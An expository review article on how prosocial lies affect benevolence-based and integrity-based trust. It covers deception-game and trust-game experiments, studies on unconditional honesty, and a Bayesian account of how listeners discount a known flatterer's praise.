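# Prosocial Lies and Trust: Effects on Perceived Benevolence and Perceived Integrity

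## What prosocial lies are and what two kinds of trust they affect

A prosocial lie is a false statement intended to both mislead and benefit the listener. Suppose an employee gives a weak presentation and a colleague tells her it was excellent. She feels better, but some weeks later she learns that he thought it was poor.

She now knows that he will say something false to her face, and she has some reason to think he did it to spare her feelings. She might sensibly keep confiding in him, or leave a project in his hands while she is away, and also stop believing him when he praises her work. It therefore helps to separate two kinds of trust. Benevolence-based trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one believes they mean well. Integrity-based trust is the willingness to rely on someone's word because one believes they are truthful.

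Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, challenged the long-held view among philosophers, psychologists and economists that deception always harms trust. They argued that earlier research had mostly studied selfish lies, so nobody could tell whether the deception or the selfishness reduced trust.

### What trust is, and what it rests on

Levine and Schweitzer use the definition of trust from Rousseau and colleagues (1998), who describe it as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because she expects someone else's intentions or behaviour to be good. A person needs trust only when she has something to lose.

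Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust in much the same way, and add that the person who trusts does so whether or not she can monitor or control the other party. They distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but his staff do not trust him, and his predictability is what stops them from telling him bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her.

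What makes one person seem more trustworthy than another? Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of earlier answers to ability, benevolence and integrity:

- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A firm may trust an analyst with technical work and still keep him away from an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other person wants to do good to her, apart from any profit to himself. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé although nobody requires or rewards it.
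- Integrity is the truster's perception that the other person keeps to a set of principles that she finds acceptable.

This definition of integrity includes a sense of justice and consistency between words and deeds, as well as honesty. It also depends on the truster's own standards, so someone who thinks kindness should come before frankness could discover a prosocial lie and see no breach of principle. Levine and Schweitzer define integrity more narrowly, as a person's ethicality and reputation for honesty. Integrity-based trust, as defined above, is narrower still, since it concerns only whether to take someone's word. Ability hardly matters in their experiments, because reporting the result of a coin flip takes no skill.

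Mayer and colleagues recognize that a person can show benevolence without integrity. They imagine a highly able manager who shows little integrity in his dealings with others but has formed an attachment to one employee, and who keeps finding resources for her at other people's expense. If she is sure of his goodwill, she has no reason to doubt how he will treat her, but she is also likely to wonder whether he will eventually treat her as he treats the others. They say only that whether she trusts him depends partly on how ready she is to trust people in general. They also propose, as hypotheses for others to test, that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a person can learn about it from third parties but has seen little of the other's goodwill, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other.

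The prosocial liar resembles this manager, but his case is harder because he deceives the person he is trying to help, whereas the manager mistreats outsiders for the employee's sake.

### Who gains and who pays

Economists classify lies by how they affect each party's payoff. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) distinguished altruistic white lies, which help someone else at the liar's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both people (in economics, a Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off). Levine and Schweitzer call Pareto white lies mutually beneficial lies. In *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021) add two harmful types: selfish lies, which benefit the liar and harm the listener, and spiteful lies, which harm both.

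The dollar amounts below are the ones that Levine and Schweitzer used, and they assume that the listener believes what she hears.

| Kind of lie | Liar's pay after truth → after lie | Listener's pay after truth → after lie |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | $2.00 → $1.75 | $0 → $1.00 |
| Prosocial, no effect on the liar | $2.00 → $2.00 | $0 → $1.00 |
| Mutually beneficial | $2.00 → $2.25 | $0 → $1.00 |
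| Selfish | $1.75 → $2.00 | $1.00 → $0 |
| Spiteful | falls | falls |

The top three rows are all prosocial lies. The table also shows selfish honesty, which is telling a truth that benefits the speaker and leaves the listener worse off than a lie would have. In the altruistic row, a speaker who tells the truth keeps an extra 25 cents and costs the listener a dollar. Honesty is not selfish in the mutually beneficial row, because telling the truth costs the speaker 25 cents.

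The term "white lie" can be confusing because researchers define it differently. Erat and Gneezy use it for lies that help others, however much is at stake. Levine and Schweitzer follow the philosopher Sissela Bok and use it for lies with small stakes, whoever benefits. By their definition, a man who blames traffic when he left late is telling a white lie, even though the lie benefits him. Prosocial lies can also have high stakes, as when some doctors misrepresent a prognosis to comfort a patient in the last weeks of life.

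Motives outside the laboratory are also more mixed than the table suggests. In Levine and Schweitzer's example, a husband whose wife asks whether she looks fat in a dress may lie both to protect her feelings and to avoid a long conversation about diet and exercise.

A generous lie is not prosocial in this sense if it helps someone other than the person deceived. Babin and Chauhan (2024), in *Replication*, repeated Erat and Gneezy's approach in a setting that resembled remote work and found the most misreporting when a charity stood to gain. A worker who inflates a report to help a charity may have excellent motives, but the person he deceives has much less reason to take the lie as a sign of goodwill towards her.

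### The deception game and the trust game

Experimenters studying how prosocial lies affect trust need lies with exact costs and benefits, which the deception game provides. In this game, a Sender knows a fact that a Receiver does not, and the Receiver's choice determines how much both are paid. Levine and Schweitzer's version with an altruistic lie works as follows.

1. A computer simulates a coin flip and shows the result, heads, to the Sender alone.
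2. The Sender sends one of two messages: that the coin landed on heads, or that it landed on tails.
3. The Receiver picks heads or tails. She has only the message to go on, and she does not know what either choice will pay.
4. If she picks the true outcome, the Sender gets $2 and she gets nothing. If she picks the wrong one, the Sender gets $1.75 and she gets $1.
5. The experimenters then tell her how the coin really landed, what the Sender knew, and what each outcome paid.

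In the last step, the listener discovers that the statement was false. In the laboratory this happens immediately, and the payoffs show the listener why the speaker lied. The employee with the weak presentation has no table of payoffs, so she has to guess why her colleague lied.

A false message is a lie only if the Sender expects it to mislead, and Senders in the game may not expect that. In an earlier version by Erat and Gneezy, the Sender saw a die roll of 2. Both players got $20 if the Receiver named that number and $30 if she named any other, yet 35% of Senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying even when everyone gains from it. Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, objected that the Receiver knew nothing about the payoffs and so had no particular reason to follow the message. A Sender who expected her to ignore it could have told the truth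 because he thought this would earn them both $30. Vanberg ran two new experiments designed to make the Receiver's response easier to predict and found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying. Levine and Schweitzer address the problem more directly by telling Senders that most Receivers choose whatever the message names. In their first study, 89% of Receivers did.

The Receiver and the Sender then play a trust game, which measures how willing the Receiver is to trust the Sender with money. The Receiver is Player 1 and the Sender is Player 2. Player 1 starts with $1. If she keeps it, Player 2 gets nothing. If she passes it, it grows to $3, and Player 2 can either keep it all or return $1.50.

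Passing is therefore a bet that he will share the money. If *p* is the chance that he shares, passing earns her 1.50 × *p* dollars on average. This is more than the certain dollar only when *p* is greater than two-thirds, so someone who cares only about her own average earnings should pass if she thinks the chance is higher than that.

In the trust game, Player 2 never makes a claim that Player 1 has to believe or doubt, so Levine and Schweitzer treat Player 1's choice to pass money as a measure of benevolence-based trust. To measure integrity-based trust, they designed the Rely-or-Verify game, in which a player either relies on another player's claim or pays to check it.

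### How often people tell such lies

The classic figures on how often people lie come from two small diary studies of the 1990s. *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996) asked 77 college students and 70 community members to record their social interactions for a week, along with every lie they told in them. Any intentional attempt to mislead counted, except answering "fine" to a perfunctory "How are you?". The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one. Most participants did not regard their lies as serious or worry much about getting caught.

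*Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships* (DePaulo and Kashy, 1998) reports that both groups were about twice as likely to tell lies that benefited themselves as lies that benefited others, so roughly a third of the lies were for someone else's benefit. Levine and Schweitzer cite this paper for the claim that most everyday lies are prosocial, which is wrong as an overall count but closer to the truth in some relationships. Between women, lies for another's benefit were as common as self-centred ones. Lies to friends tended to be altruistic, while lies to acquaintances and strangers tended to be self-centred. "Altruistic" in the diaries means only that the lie was for someone else's benefit, whether or not it cost the liar anything. In these lies, people pretended to like things more than they did, or claimed to agree when they disagreed.

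In a more recent study, 632 people recorded their lies over 91 days and averaged about two a day, much like DePaulo's students. But roughly three-quarters of the participants lied at consistently low rates, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies, so the average does not describe the typical participant. Almost 90% of the lies were little white lies, a category based on how minor a lie is rather than on who benefits. The proportion of everyday lies that are prosocial in the strict sense is therefore uncertain, though a substantial minority seems the safest guess.

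People seem much less willing to tell a prosocial lie when it costs them money than when they also gain from it. *Lying aversion and prosocial behaviour* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015), an early preprint, describes a deception game in which a successful lie by the Sender raised the listener's pay from 20 to 30 cents. When the lie raised the Sender's own pay by the same amount, 62% of Senders lied. When it cost the Sender one cent, 19% did.

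### Three views of the listener's response

Views differ on how discovering a kind lie affects the listener's trust. On one view, the lie builds trust because it is evidence that the speaker cares about her, and she becomes more willing to depend on him, as Levine and Schweitzer's participants did. On a second view, every lie reduces the speaker's credibility, however good the motive, because the listener now knows that he will say false things when he thinks it best for her, and she cannot be sure what else he would lie about. On a third view, she discounts only the sort of remark he would have made whether or not it was true. An employee who knows that her colleague praises every presentation learns little from his praise of hers, but she need not think any worse of him, and she may still believe him about the time of a meeting. The first view is mainly about what the listener will entrust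 to the speaker, so it could be right even if she never believes another of his compliments. The second and third are about whether she believes what he says, and they differ on whether her doubt extends to his word in general.

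## The view that kind lies build trust

Before trusting someone, a person needs to know whether he will take advantage of her. Levine and Schweitzer argue that his goodwill is a more direct guide to this than his honesty. Someone who cares about her is unlikely to exploit her even if he sometimes lies to her, but a truthful person who doesn't care about her could exploit her openly.

They also conjecture that people value rules like honesty and fairness mostly because the rules protect people from harm. They write that benevolence "may be the primary concern and integrity may be a derivative, secondary concern". Similarly, according to *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023), recent research has largely concluded that moral judgments in general are ultimately based on concerns about harm. If this is right, a lie that protects the listener breaks the rule against lying but serves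 its purpose, so the listener should lose little trust in the person who told it.

Levine and Schweitzer find some support for this view in research on organized crime. Members of crime rings trust one another a great deal because they look after their own, even though they know that their fellow members mistreat outsiders. But a prosocial liar deceives the person whose trust is in question, not an outsider. A better test would have someone lie to a person for her own good, tell her about the lie, and then see whether she trusts him.

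### Three experiments with the trust game

In Study 1a, Levine and Schweitzer recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them were Receivers in the coin-flip game described above, with the payoffs for an altruistic lie. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive either a true or a false message. After learning whether the message was true and what each choice paid, participants decided whether to pass their dollar to the same partner in the trust game.

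Of the 121 participants who passed the comprehension checks (four failed), 56% passed the money if their partner had lied to them, compared with 32% if he had been honest. The participants knew about the lie. On a seven-point scale, they rated the liar's deceptiveness at 5.37 and the honest partner's at 2.88. But they also thought the liar was kinder (4.19 against 3.45) and were more confident that he would return money (3.77 against 2.72).

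The groups were small, and if they were about equal in size, the true gap in passing rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points. The gap may also reflect gratitude rather than trust, since most people with a lying partner had just earned a dollar because of him, while most people with an honest partner had earned nothing. Levine and Schweitzer report that the result did not depend on whether the participant had followed the message, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but only about 13 people had ignored the message.

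Study 1b gives stronger evidence against gratitude as the explanation. Each of 257 university students played the trust game with someone who had lied, or told the truth, to a different person. The students did not learn how they had done in their own deception game until the end. Of those paired with a liar, 39% passed the money, compared with 21% of those paired with a truth-teller. Both figures are lower than in Study 1a, perhaps partly because passing was a worse bet. The students started with $2, which grew to $5 if they passed it, and a partner who shared would return $2.50. Passing therefore paid off on average only if the chance of sharing was above 80%, compared with two-thirds in Study 1a.

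Perhaps the students felt that someone who had given up money for a stranger deserved compensation. To test this, Study 2 used lies that cost the liar nothing or earned him 25 cents. The 293 online participants again only learned about the lie. They then chose whether to pass a partner four lottery tickets for a $25 prize. The tickets would triple to twelve if passed, and a partner who shared would return six. Overall, 63% passed their tickets to a liar and 37% to a truth-teller.

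| Study | Whom the Sender addressed | Effect of lying on the Sender's pay | Passed to liar | Passed to truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The participant | Loses $0.25 | 56% | 32% |
| 1b | Someone else | Loses $0.25 | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | Someone else | No change | 69% | 37% |
| 2 | Someone else | Gains $0.25 | 59% | 36% |

The last row supports the view most strongly. The truth-teller there cost the other player a dollar but was not being selfish, and participants still trusted him less than a liar who had made money from the lie. Levine and Schweitzer conclude that people trust those who help others, even when the help is self-serving. In all four rows, however, the truth left the listener worse off. Two further experiments, Studies 3a and 3b, tested what happens when the truth helps the listener.

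Participants trusted the liar more than the truth-teller, but they did not trust him much. His average trust rating was below the midpoint of the scale in all three studies, and in Study 1b most students who met a liar kept their money.

Some people also seem to have thought less of the liar for lying. In Study 1b, students on average rated liars as both more deceptive and more benevolent than truth-tellers. Yet across all the students, those who rated their partner as more deceptive tended to rate him as less benevolent (a correlation of −0.29, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). For both to be true, students who judged the same type of partner must have tended to rate him as less benevolent the more deceptive they found him.

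No other research team appears to have published a direct replication of the trust effect. Levine and Schweitzer found it again in their later studies, and they say they set each study's sample size or length in advance and dropped no conditions or variables from the reported analyses. That is reassuring, but all the evidence comes from one pair of researchers using closely related games. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists Vanberg's experiments in its atlas of replications as the only replication of Erat and Gneezy, with the outcome "statistically successful but flawed". Those experiments examined why Senders tell the truth, so they did not test whether listeners trust a kind liar afterwards.

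### Whether people think the kind liar is a good person

If people care more about protection from harm than about honesty, they should also think well of someone who lies to help. Levine and Schweitzer (2014) tested this in *Are liars ethical?* with a similar game, in which the Sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported it to the Receiver. Their first study used the same payoffs as Study 1a of the trust paper, but participants only judged the Sender.

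The 196 participants rated the altruistic liar's moral character at 5.03 out of 7 and the selfish truth-teller's at 4.30. They also rated the liar as more benevolent (5.36 against 3.98) but much less honest (3.50 against 5.06), so they judged him more moral without treating his lie as a kind of honesty.

The second study, with 211 participants, separated the effect of lying from the effects of the Sender's motive and the result. For some Senders the truth helped the Receiver and a lie hurt her, and for others it was the other way round. Senders also knew that the computer would sometimes replace their message with the opposite one, so a Sender could try to help and fail. Whether the Receiver was actually helped made no difference to the ratings. Good intentions raised a Sender's moral rating from 3.71 to 5.21, while lying lowered it from 4.98 to 3.97. Participants still rated the altruistic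 liar higher than the selfish truth-teller (4.80 against 4.31), but they thought he was less benevolent than a Sender who helped by telling the truth (4.97 against 5.64).

In the third study, 269 online participants judged several kinds of lie, including some that affected nobody's pay. They gave people who told these lies a moral rating of 3.58, compared with 4.52 for people who told the truth in the same situation. If people valued honesty only because it protects them, these lies should not have damaged the liar's reputation.

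A defender of the view could reply that people often see harm in acts that hurt nobody, as other research cited by Levine and Schweitzer has found. The ratings offer some support for this, because participants also rated people whose lies didn't help the Receiver as less benevolent than truth-tellers (3.41 against 4.13). But those ratings may simply mean that one bad act makes a person look worse in every respect. Levine and Schweitzer describe the result as a direct distaste for lying. On that reading, kindness could still often outweigh honesty, but it is hard to maintain that honesty matters only because it protects people.

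When the lie helped the Receiver, the ratings reversed. Participants rated the liar at 5.03 and the truth-teller at 3.87 when lying cost the Sender nothing, and at 4.75 and 3.93 when it cost him 25 cents, so the sacrifice did not raise the liar's rating. The truth-teller sent the same true message for the same pay throughout, but participants rated him lower when an altruistic lie would have helped the Receiver (3.93) than when a lie would have changed nothing (4.52). They marked him down partly for passing up a chance to help.

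### Judging a bad cook

In these games, the truth about a coin flip costs the Receiver money and is of no use to her. Honest feedback can be useful, because a cook who hears that a bad dish was delicious may serve it again.

Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, examined feedback of this kind in two studies with 886 people in total. According to Science in Poland's *We value honesty but consider 'prosocial liars' more moral, study finds*, the participants were Americans recruited online, who read about people evaluating two cooks whose dishes had failed. Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral* (2026) describes the cooks as Kate, who welcomes criticism and learns from it, and Amy, who finds it demoralizing. Some evaluators told the truth, some gave false praise, and some adjusted to the cook, telling Kate the truth and praising Amy's dish.

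As in the number game, participants thought the prosocial liars were more moral than the honest evaluators. They did not think the evaluator who adjusted to each cook was less moral than the honest one, even though he was inconsistent.

But when participants had to choose someone to evaluate their own work, about 70% wanted an honest person, Science in Poland reports. They also preferred honest evaluators for others, so their preference was not just due to a belief that they could take criticism better than most people. They were more willing to choose a liar, or someone who adjusted their feedback to the listener, when the recipient was known to take criticism badly.

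People can admire someone for a kind lie and still not want that person to evaluate their work. This fits the distinction between benevolence-based and integrity-based trust, because an evaluator is useful only if their word is reliable. Levine and Schweitzer's Study 4 found that prosocial lies raised benevolence-based trust and lowered integrity-based trust. The cooking studies, however, asked about imagined people, and nobody in the stories faced the consequences of bad advice.

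In an earlier experiment, reported in *I Like the Food You Made!*, Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) asked 455 people to choose between telling a stranger the blunt truth about a badly made dish and telling a prosocial lie. Participants were most inclined to give false praise when the stranger cared about cooking and was very sensitive to criticism. The harm they expected the truth to do partly explained their choices, as one would expect if people put protecting others first. The result is still awkward, because a cook who wants to excel has more use for accurate criticism than one who doesn't care.

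### When the listener has to guess the motive

Levine and Schweitzer suggest that parents and leaders who condemn lying while doing it themselves could openly accept some kinds of deception and teach others when and how to lie. They also advise managers to consider whether honesty is always the best policy, since kindness may sometimes build more trust.

Their experiments give this advice only limited support, as they partly acknowledge. Outside the laboratory, listeners have no table of payoffs to show them the speaker's motive. Levine and Schweitzer return to the husband who lies about his wife's dress. He seems kind if the couple are on holiday and she has nothing else to wear, but much less so if she could easily change and he is merely impatient. The same lie can be kind or unkind depending on whether she could still have acted on the truth.

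The same difficulty arises in medicine, where more is at stake. In a survey that Levine and Schweitzer cite, more than 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% explicitly lied to patients. The doctors may well have meant to be kind, but according to Levine and Schweitzer, Wang and Murnighan (2013) found that people can see little benevolence in some well-meant lies, such as a lie told to a patient, and trust the liar less as a result. Good intentions don't help the liar much if the listener cannot see them or thinks he had no right to decide what was good for her.

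The effect of kind lies on trust may also change as two people get to know each other. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that kind lies may help most early in a relationship, when people want emotional security, and that honesty may later become a stronger sign of intimacy than kindness. Mayer and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite order, with integrity mattering most at the start and benevolence mattering more over time. The players in the trust experiments were strangers who made one decision about each other, so the results cannot settle this disagreement or show what happens when someone keeps telling kind lies to the same person. Levine and Schweitzer recognize that someone who does this could gain a reputation for dishonesty, which might make their kind words less credible.

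## The view that every lie costs the speaker credibility

In her 1978 book *Lying*, Sissela Bok argued that people who tell well-meant lies count the good a particular lie will do but leave out how lying affects trust in general. A doctor who gives a patient a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, may be right that believing in it will make the patient feel better. But other doctors can reason the same way, and once the practice is common, patients have less reason to believe what any doctor tells them about a pill. Each doctor causes only a little of that loss of trust, so each can easily ignore it.

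Bok describes trust in people's truthfulness as "a foundation of relations among human beings", as quoted in WWURA's *Lying*, a review published at Western Washington University. She also points out that liars don't want others to lie to them. They want to be free riders, who enjoy the benefits of general honesty without contributing to it. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* raises the difficulty that benefiting from other people's honesty doesn't by itself give someone a reason to be honest. If he cares only about himself, he does best when everyone else tells the truth and he lies. A review in The New York Review of Books also discusses the opposite worry, that lying is so much a part of social life that a burst of truth-telling would wreck our institutions.

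The damage a lie does to the liar's own credibility is easier to study than its damage to trust across a whole society, which is hard to measure. Even a selfish person has reason to care about their own credibility.

Emma Levine, who ran the trust-game experiments with Schweitzer, acknowledges in the Chicago Booth interview *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust* that any lie, prosocial or selfish, harms integrity-based trust. She says she might still count on the liar to help her, but she would be less likely to believe him. She and Schweitzer found this for prosocial lies in their Study 4.

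Levine became interested in the subject because of her wedding. Her grandfather wanted to invite his friends, and her mother promised Levine that they wouldn't be invited. Her mother then secretly photocopied the invitations and mailed them to his friends. Levine found out when presents arrived from strangers, and she was amused rather than angry. But if her mother now promised to keep someone off a guest list, Levine would have good reason to check.

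### Children who lie politely

Brimbal and Crossman (2022) found a similar split in how adults judge children. Reynolds (2023) reports in *We give kids mixed messages about lying* that 438 adults, including 142 parents, watched eight videos in which a child lied or told the truth, either bluntly or subtly. In one scenario, a sibling gave a terrible musical performance. The blunt liar called it the best ever, the subtle liar called it "pretty good", the subtle truth-teller said it was "not great", and the blunt truth-teller said it was terrible.

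In *Adults prefer kids who lie to ones who tell blunt truths*, Brimbal (2023) reports that adults rated the general disposition of children who told polite lies more positively than that of children who told the truth bluntly. But they still thought the polite liars were less trustworthy than children who told the truth. Children who told the truth subtly were rated best of all.

In other videos, a child lied to a parent to protect a sibling, for example about where the sibling was. Adults generally judged these liars more harshly than honest children. These lies were not strictly prosocial, because they did not benefit the parent who heard them. In these scenarios, adults also liked blunt truth-tellers less than subtle ones but trusted them more. In a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, Brimbal and Crossman suggest that people assume anyone who gives such a blunt assessment must be honest.

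The researchers had told the adults which children were lying, so it is not surprising that the adults then rated those children as less trustworthy. The ratings don't show how much the adults would have believed the same children about something else.

### Checking before telling the truth

A person can lose credibility without lying, merely by showing that he might. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for this from five main experiments and ten supplementary studies comparing two kinds of speaker. One tells the truth without finding out whom it will hurt ("unconditional honesty"), while the other finds out first and then decides whether to tell the truth ("looking").

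In Study 1, 199 people read about an employee who is about to give an important presentation and asks a colleague how she looks in an ill-fitting suit. When participants knew that she had nothing else to wear, 55% thought that lying was the most ethical choice. When they knew that she could change, 78% favoured honesty. When they didn't know whether she could change, 58% said that the colleague should tell her the truth, 13% said he should lie, and only 29% said he should find out before answering, even though that information seems well worth having.

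Study 2 tested whether people would believe such a speaker. The 240 participants learned about a Communicator who had to report the result of a coin flip. One report would earn his partner $1 and the other would cost the partner $1, but he didn't know which was which. Some participants learned that he had reported the true result straight away. The others learned that he had asked to see the amounts first, and they never found out what he reported.

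Participants then guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. The Communicator, who knew the answer, gave them advice, and they could revise their guess. They earned a bonus for getting within $1 of the true amount, but they didn't know whether he had been given an incentive to mislead them. Jensen and colleagues measured how far they followed his advice:

weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

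A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means she adopted it completely. The average was 0.68 for the unconditionally honest Communicator and 0.52 for the one who had looked. At these averages, a participant who first guessed $10 and was then told $20 by the Communicator would move to $16.80 in the first case and $15.20 in the second.

This is a fairly direct measure of integrity-based trust, and the person who lost some of it had not been caught in a lie. This study alone provides only modest evidence, since ratings of the Communicator's trustworthiness differed in the same direction but not significantly. In Study 4, however, 448 people read that someone would either give a coworker honest feedback whatever the effect or look for more information first. They said they would trust the unconditionally honest person's advice more and ask for it more often. They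 also preferred that person as a friend, coworker, manager and leader.

### Why people fear the harmful lie

Jensen and colleagues argue that people care more about avoiding harmful lies than about allowing kind ones, so they think a rule of always telling the truth is worthwhile even though it excludes both.

Supporters of this view cite ratings of moral character from Levine and Schweitzer's 2014 number game. On a seven-point scale, people who told a helpful truth scored 5.59 and people who told a harmful lie scored 3.16, the only score below the midpoint. Lying therefore lowered a speaker's rating by almost two and a half points when it harmed the listener, while people who told a kind lie scored only about half a point higher than people who told a selfish truth.

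As a rough calculation, suppose the truth is equally likely to help or to hurt. The loss from a harmful lie is about five times the gain from a kind one. A speaker who considers whether the truth would help or hurt before deciding whether to lie therefore does better than one who always tells the truth only if he is at least five times as likely to tell a kind lie when the truth would hurt as he is to tell a harmful lie when it would help.

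In Study 3, Jensen and colleagues asked 450 people to judge a Communicator and predict what he would do. Another 189 people played the game, and 154 of them looked at the amounts before reporting.

| After looking, chance of lying when | Observers' prediction | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| the truth would hurt the partner | 48% | 45% |
| the truth would help the partner | 25% | 1% |

Kind lies were about 35 times as likely as harmful ones, which would favour the speaker who looked. Observers thought they were only about twice as likely, and if that were true, they would have been right to prefer the speaker who never looked. The calculation is only illustrative, because it applies moral ratings from one game to behaviour in another.

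The observers were badly wrong about this game, where players had nothing to gain by hurting their partners, but they may have been closer to right about life outside it, where people who lie often do gain. They also seem to have been thinking beyond the game. Their moral ratings of the Communicator depended much more on whether they thought he told harmful lies in general than on what they expected him to do with the coin flip.

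Good intentions don't remove the danger either. The colleague may decide to lie only if the employee has no other suit, and then wrongly conclude that she has none. Jensen and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate the harm of honest feedback and underestimate its benefits. So even a listener who is certain that a speaker means well might prefer him to tell her the truth and let her decide what to do with it.

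### How this fits with approval of kind lies

People who approve of a specific prosocial lie usually know how it turned out. Levine and Schweitzer's participants could see from a table of payoffs that the lie had helped, so they had no reason to worry that it was harmful. When people judge a speaker's general policy, they don't know what he will lie about next. They can consistently approve of a lie they know was helpful and still want a speaker who doesn't lie.

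If fear of harmful lies explains the preference for unconditional honesty, the preference should disappear when such lies are impossible. Jensen and colleagues tested this in Study 5 with 770 people. One report would now earn the partner $5 and the other would cost the partner $2. In one version, the Communicator who looked had committed in advance to giving whichever report would earn the partner $5, true or false. Participants rated his morality at 5.34, the same as the unconditionally honest Communicator's. Without the commitment, the Communicator who looked scored 4.69 and the unconditionally honest one scored 5.41.

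The same pattern appeared when they combined 13 of their studies. Unconditional honesty had an advantage of about half a standard deviation when looking could lead to harm, and no reliable advantage when it couldn't.

This is a problem for the view that people object to every lie as such. The participants knew that the committed Communicator would lie whenever a lie helped his partner, and they thought no worse of him. But they were rating his morality, not deciding whether to believe him. If he always makes the report that earns his partner $5, his partner can be certain of his goodwill but can't learn from his report how the coin landed.

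Other results suggest that honesty has some value of its own. In two supplementary studies, the Communicator knew which choice would help his partner and could find out whether it involved lying. Participants rewarded unconditional honesty, but they did not similarly reward him for helping without checking. This result fits poorly with Levine and Schweitzer's conjecture that benevolence is the primary concern and integrity a secondary one. In Study 5, participants' beliefs about how deeply the Communicator valued honesty also helped to explain their ratings, even when he had committed to avoiding harmful lies.

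But people may reward someone more for appearing honest than for being honest. According to Jensen and colleagues, Huppert and colleagues (2023) found that people were more willing to trust and vote for someone who said that lying is never acceptable than for someone who said it sometimes is, even when both lied. So a person who tells kind lies has an incentive to deny that he would ever tell one, which gives listeners another reason to doubt him if they find out that he does.

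### How lying affects the liar's own trust

Lies may also damage a relationship when nobody discovers them. In *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke (2023) mainly examined whether people who lie become less trusting and feel less close to the person they are talking to.

In their main experiment, 208 pairs of strangers chatted by text for up to 25 minutes. They were to imagine they were considering each other as roommates and discuss questions such as what their most treasured memory was. The researchers randomly assigned some of the people who answered first to lie throughout the conversation and the rest to be honest. Everyone who answered second was supposed to be honest.

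The liars thought their partners were less honest than the truth-tellers thought theirs were, although the partners in both groups reported almost no lying. Sprigings and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume that others behave as they do. The liars' distrust was associated with feeling less close to their partners. This suggests how lying could erode the general trust that Bok cares about even if no one is caught.

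When one member of a pair was lying, closeness across both members was about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale. Sprigings and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the liars and their partners, so the people who heard the lies may have felt less close too. If so, it was probably not because they had noticed the lies, since only 10 of 209 said they had suspected their partner of lying.

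These lies were not prosocial, however, because the liars' partners gained nothing from them. The liars also lied from start to finish because the researchers told them to. Someone who gives a friend one false compliment in an otherwise honest conversation may feel differently. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly record their plans before collecting the data.

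Their survey of 399 people is more relevant to kind lies. Those who more often lied to spare someone's feelings or avoid conflict tended to be lonelier (a correlation of 0.30) and slightly less trusting of others (−0.17). The link with loneliness remained after the researchers controlled for the number and variety of people's close contacts.

*On Deception and Social Connection*, a plain-language summary of the research, concludes that even telling your partner you like their dress has consequences. The survey can't show that, because lonely people may tell more polite lies for fear of losing the friends they have. The data fitted both an explanation in which loneliness leads to distrust and one in which distrust leads to loneliness.

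## The view that listeners discount the words of a known kind liar

Suppose the employee whose colleague praises every presentation gives an excellent one. He sincerely tells her it was excellent, but she learns nothing from his praise because he would have said the same thing if it had been dreadful.

For economists who model communication, the main harm of his kind lies is that he can no longer reassure the listener when he is telling her the truth. This happens even if nobody feels betrayed or thinks less of him.

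### What praise is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, gives the size of the loss. Let *p* be the chance that the presentation was good, as she sees it before he speaks. He always says "good" when it was good, and he says "good" with probability *k* when it was bad. So the probability that she hears true praise is *p*, and the probability that she hears false praise is (1 − *p*) × *k*. Her confidence after a compliment should equal the share of his praise that is true:

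confidence after "good" = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*)

Suppose 60 of every 100 presentations like hers are good. If he praises all 60 and falsely praises 20 of the 40 bad ones, 60 of his 80 compliments are true, so a compliment should leave her 75% confident that her presentation was good.

| How often he praises a bad presentation (*k*) | Her confidence after "good" | Her confidence after "bad" |
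|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 100% | 0% |
| Half the time (0.5) | 75% | 0% |
| Always (1) | 60% | He never says it |

In the bottom row, his praise doesn't change her belief about the presentation, so it carries no information. If he sometimes criticizes bad presentations, though, she can be certain his criticism is true, because he never says "bad" about a good one.

The lies also do less for her feelings than he might hope. Suppose her happiness rises in step with her confidence. If he never lies, she is 100% confident after a good presentation and 0% confident after a bad one, which averages 60% over many presentations. If he lies half the time, she is 75% confident after a good presentation. After a bad one she is at 75% when he lies and at 0% when he doesn't, or 37.5% on average. Over many presentations that is still 60%. His lies take confidence away from her when she has done well and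 give it to her when she has done badly. (This assumes that she knows roughly how often he lies. If she believed every compliment, she really would feel better.)

His lies can also lead her to make worse decisions. Suppose she will enter a presentation in a competition only if she is at least 80% sure it is good. By the same formula, his praise can persuade her only if he lies about at most 37.5% of bad presentations. If he lies about half of them, she never enters, even with the presentations he sincerely admired.

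On this view, a listener doubts a known kind liar when he might be speaking to spare someone's feelings. If she already knew how often he flatters people, catching him in one more false compliment gives her no reason to change her opinion of him. It also gives her no reason to doubt him about the time of a meeting, since getting it wrong would spare nobody's feelings.

### Honest speakers who are not believed

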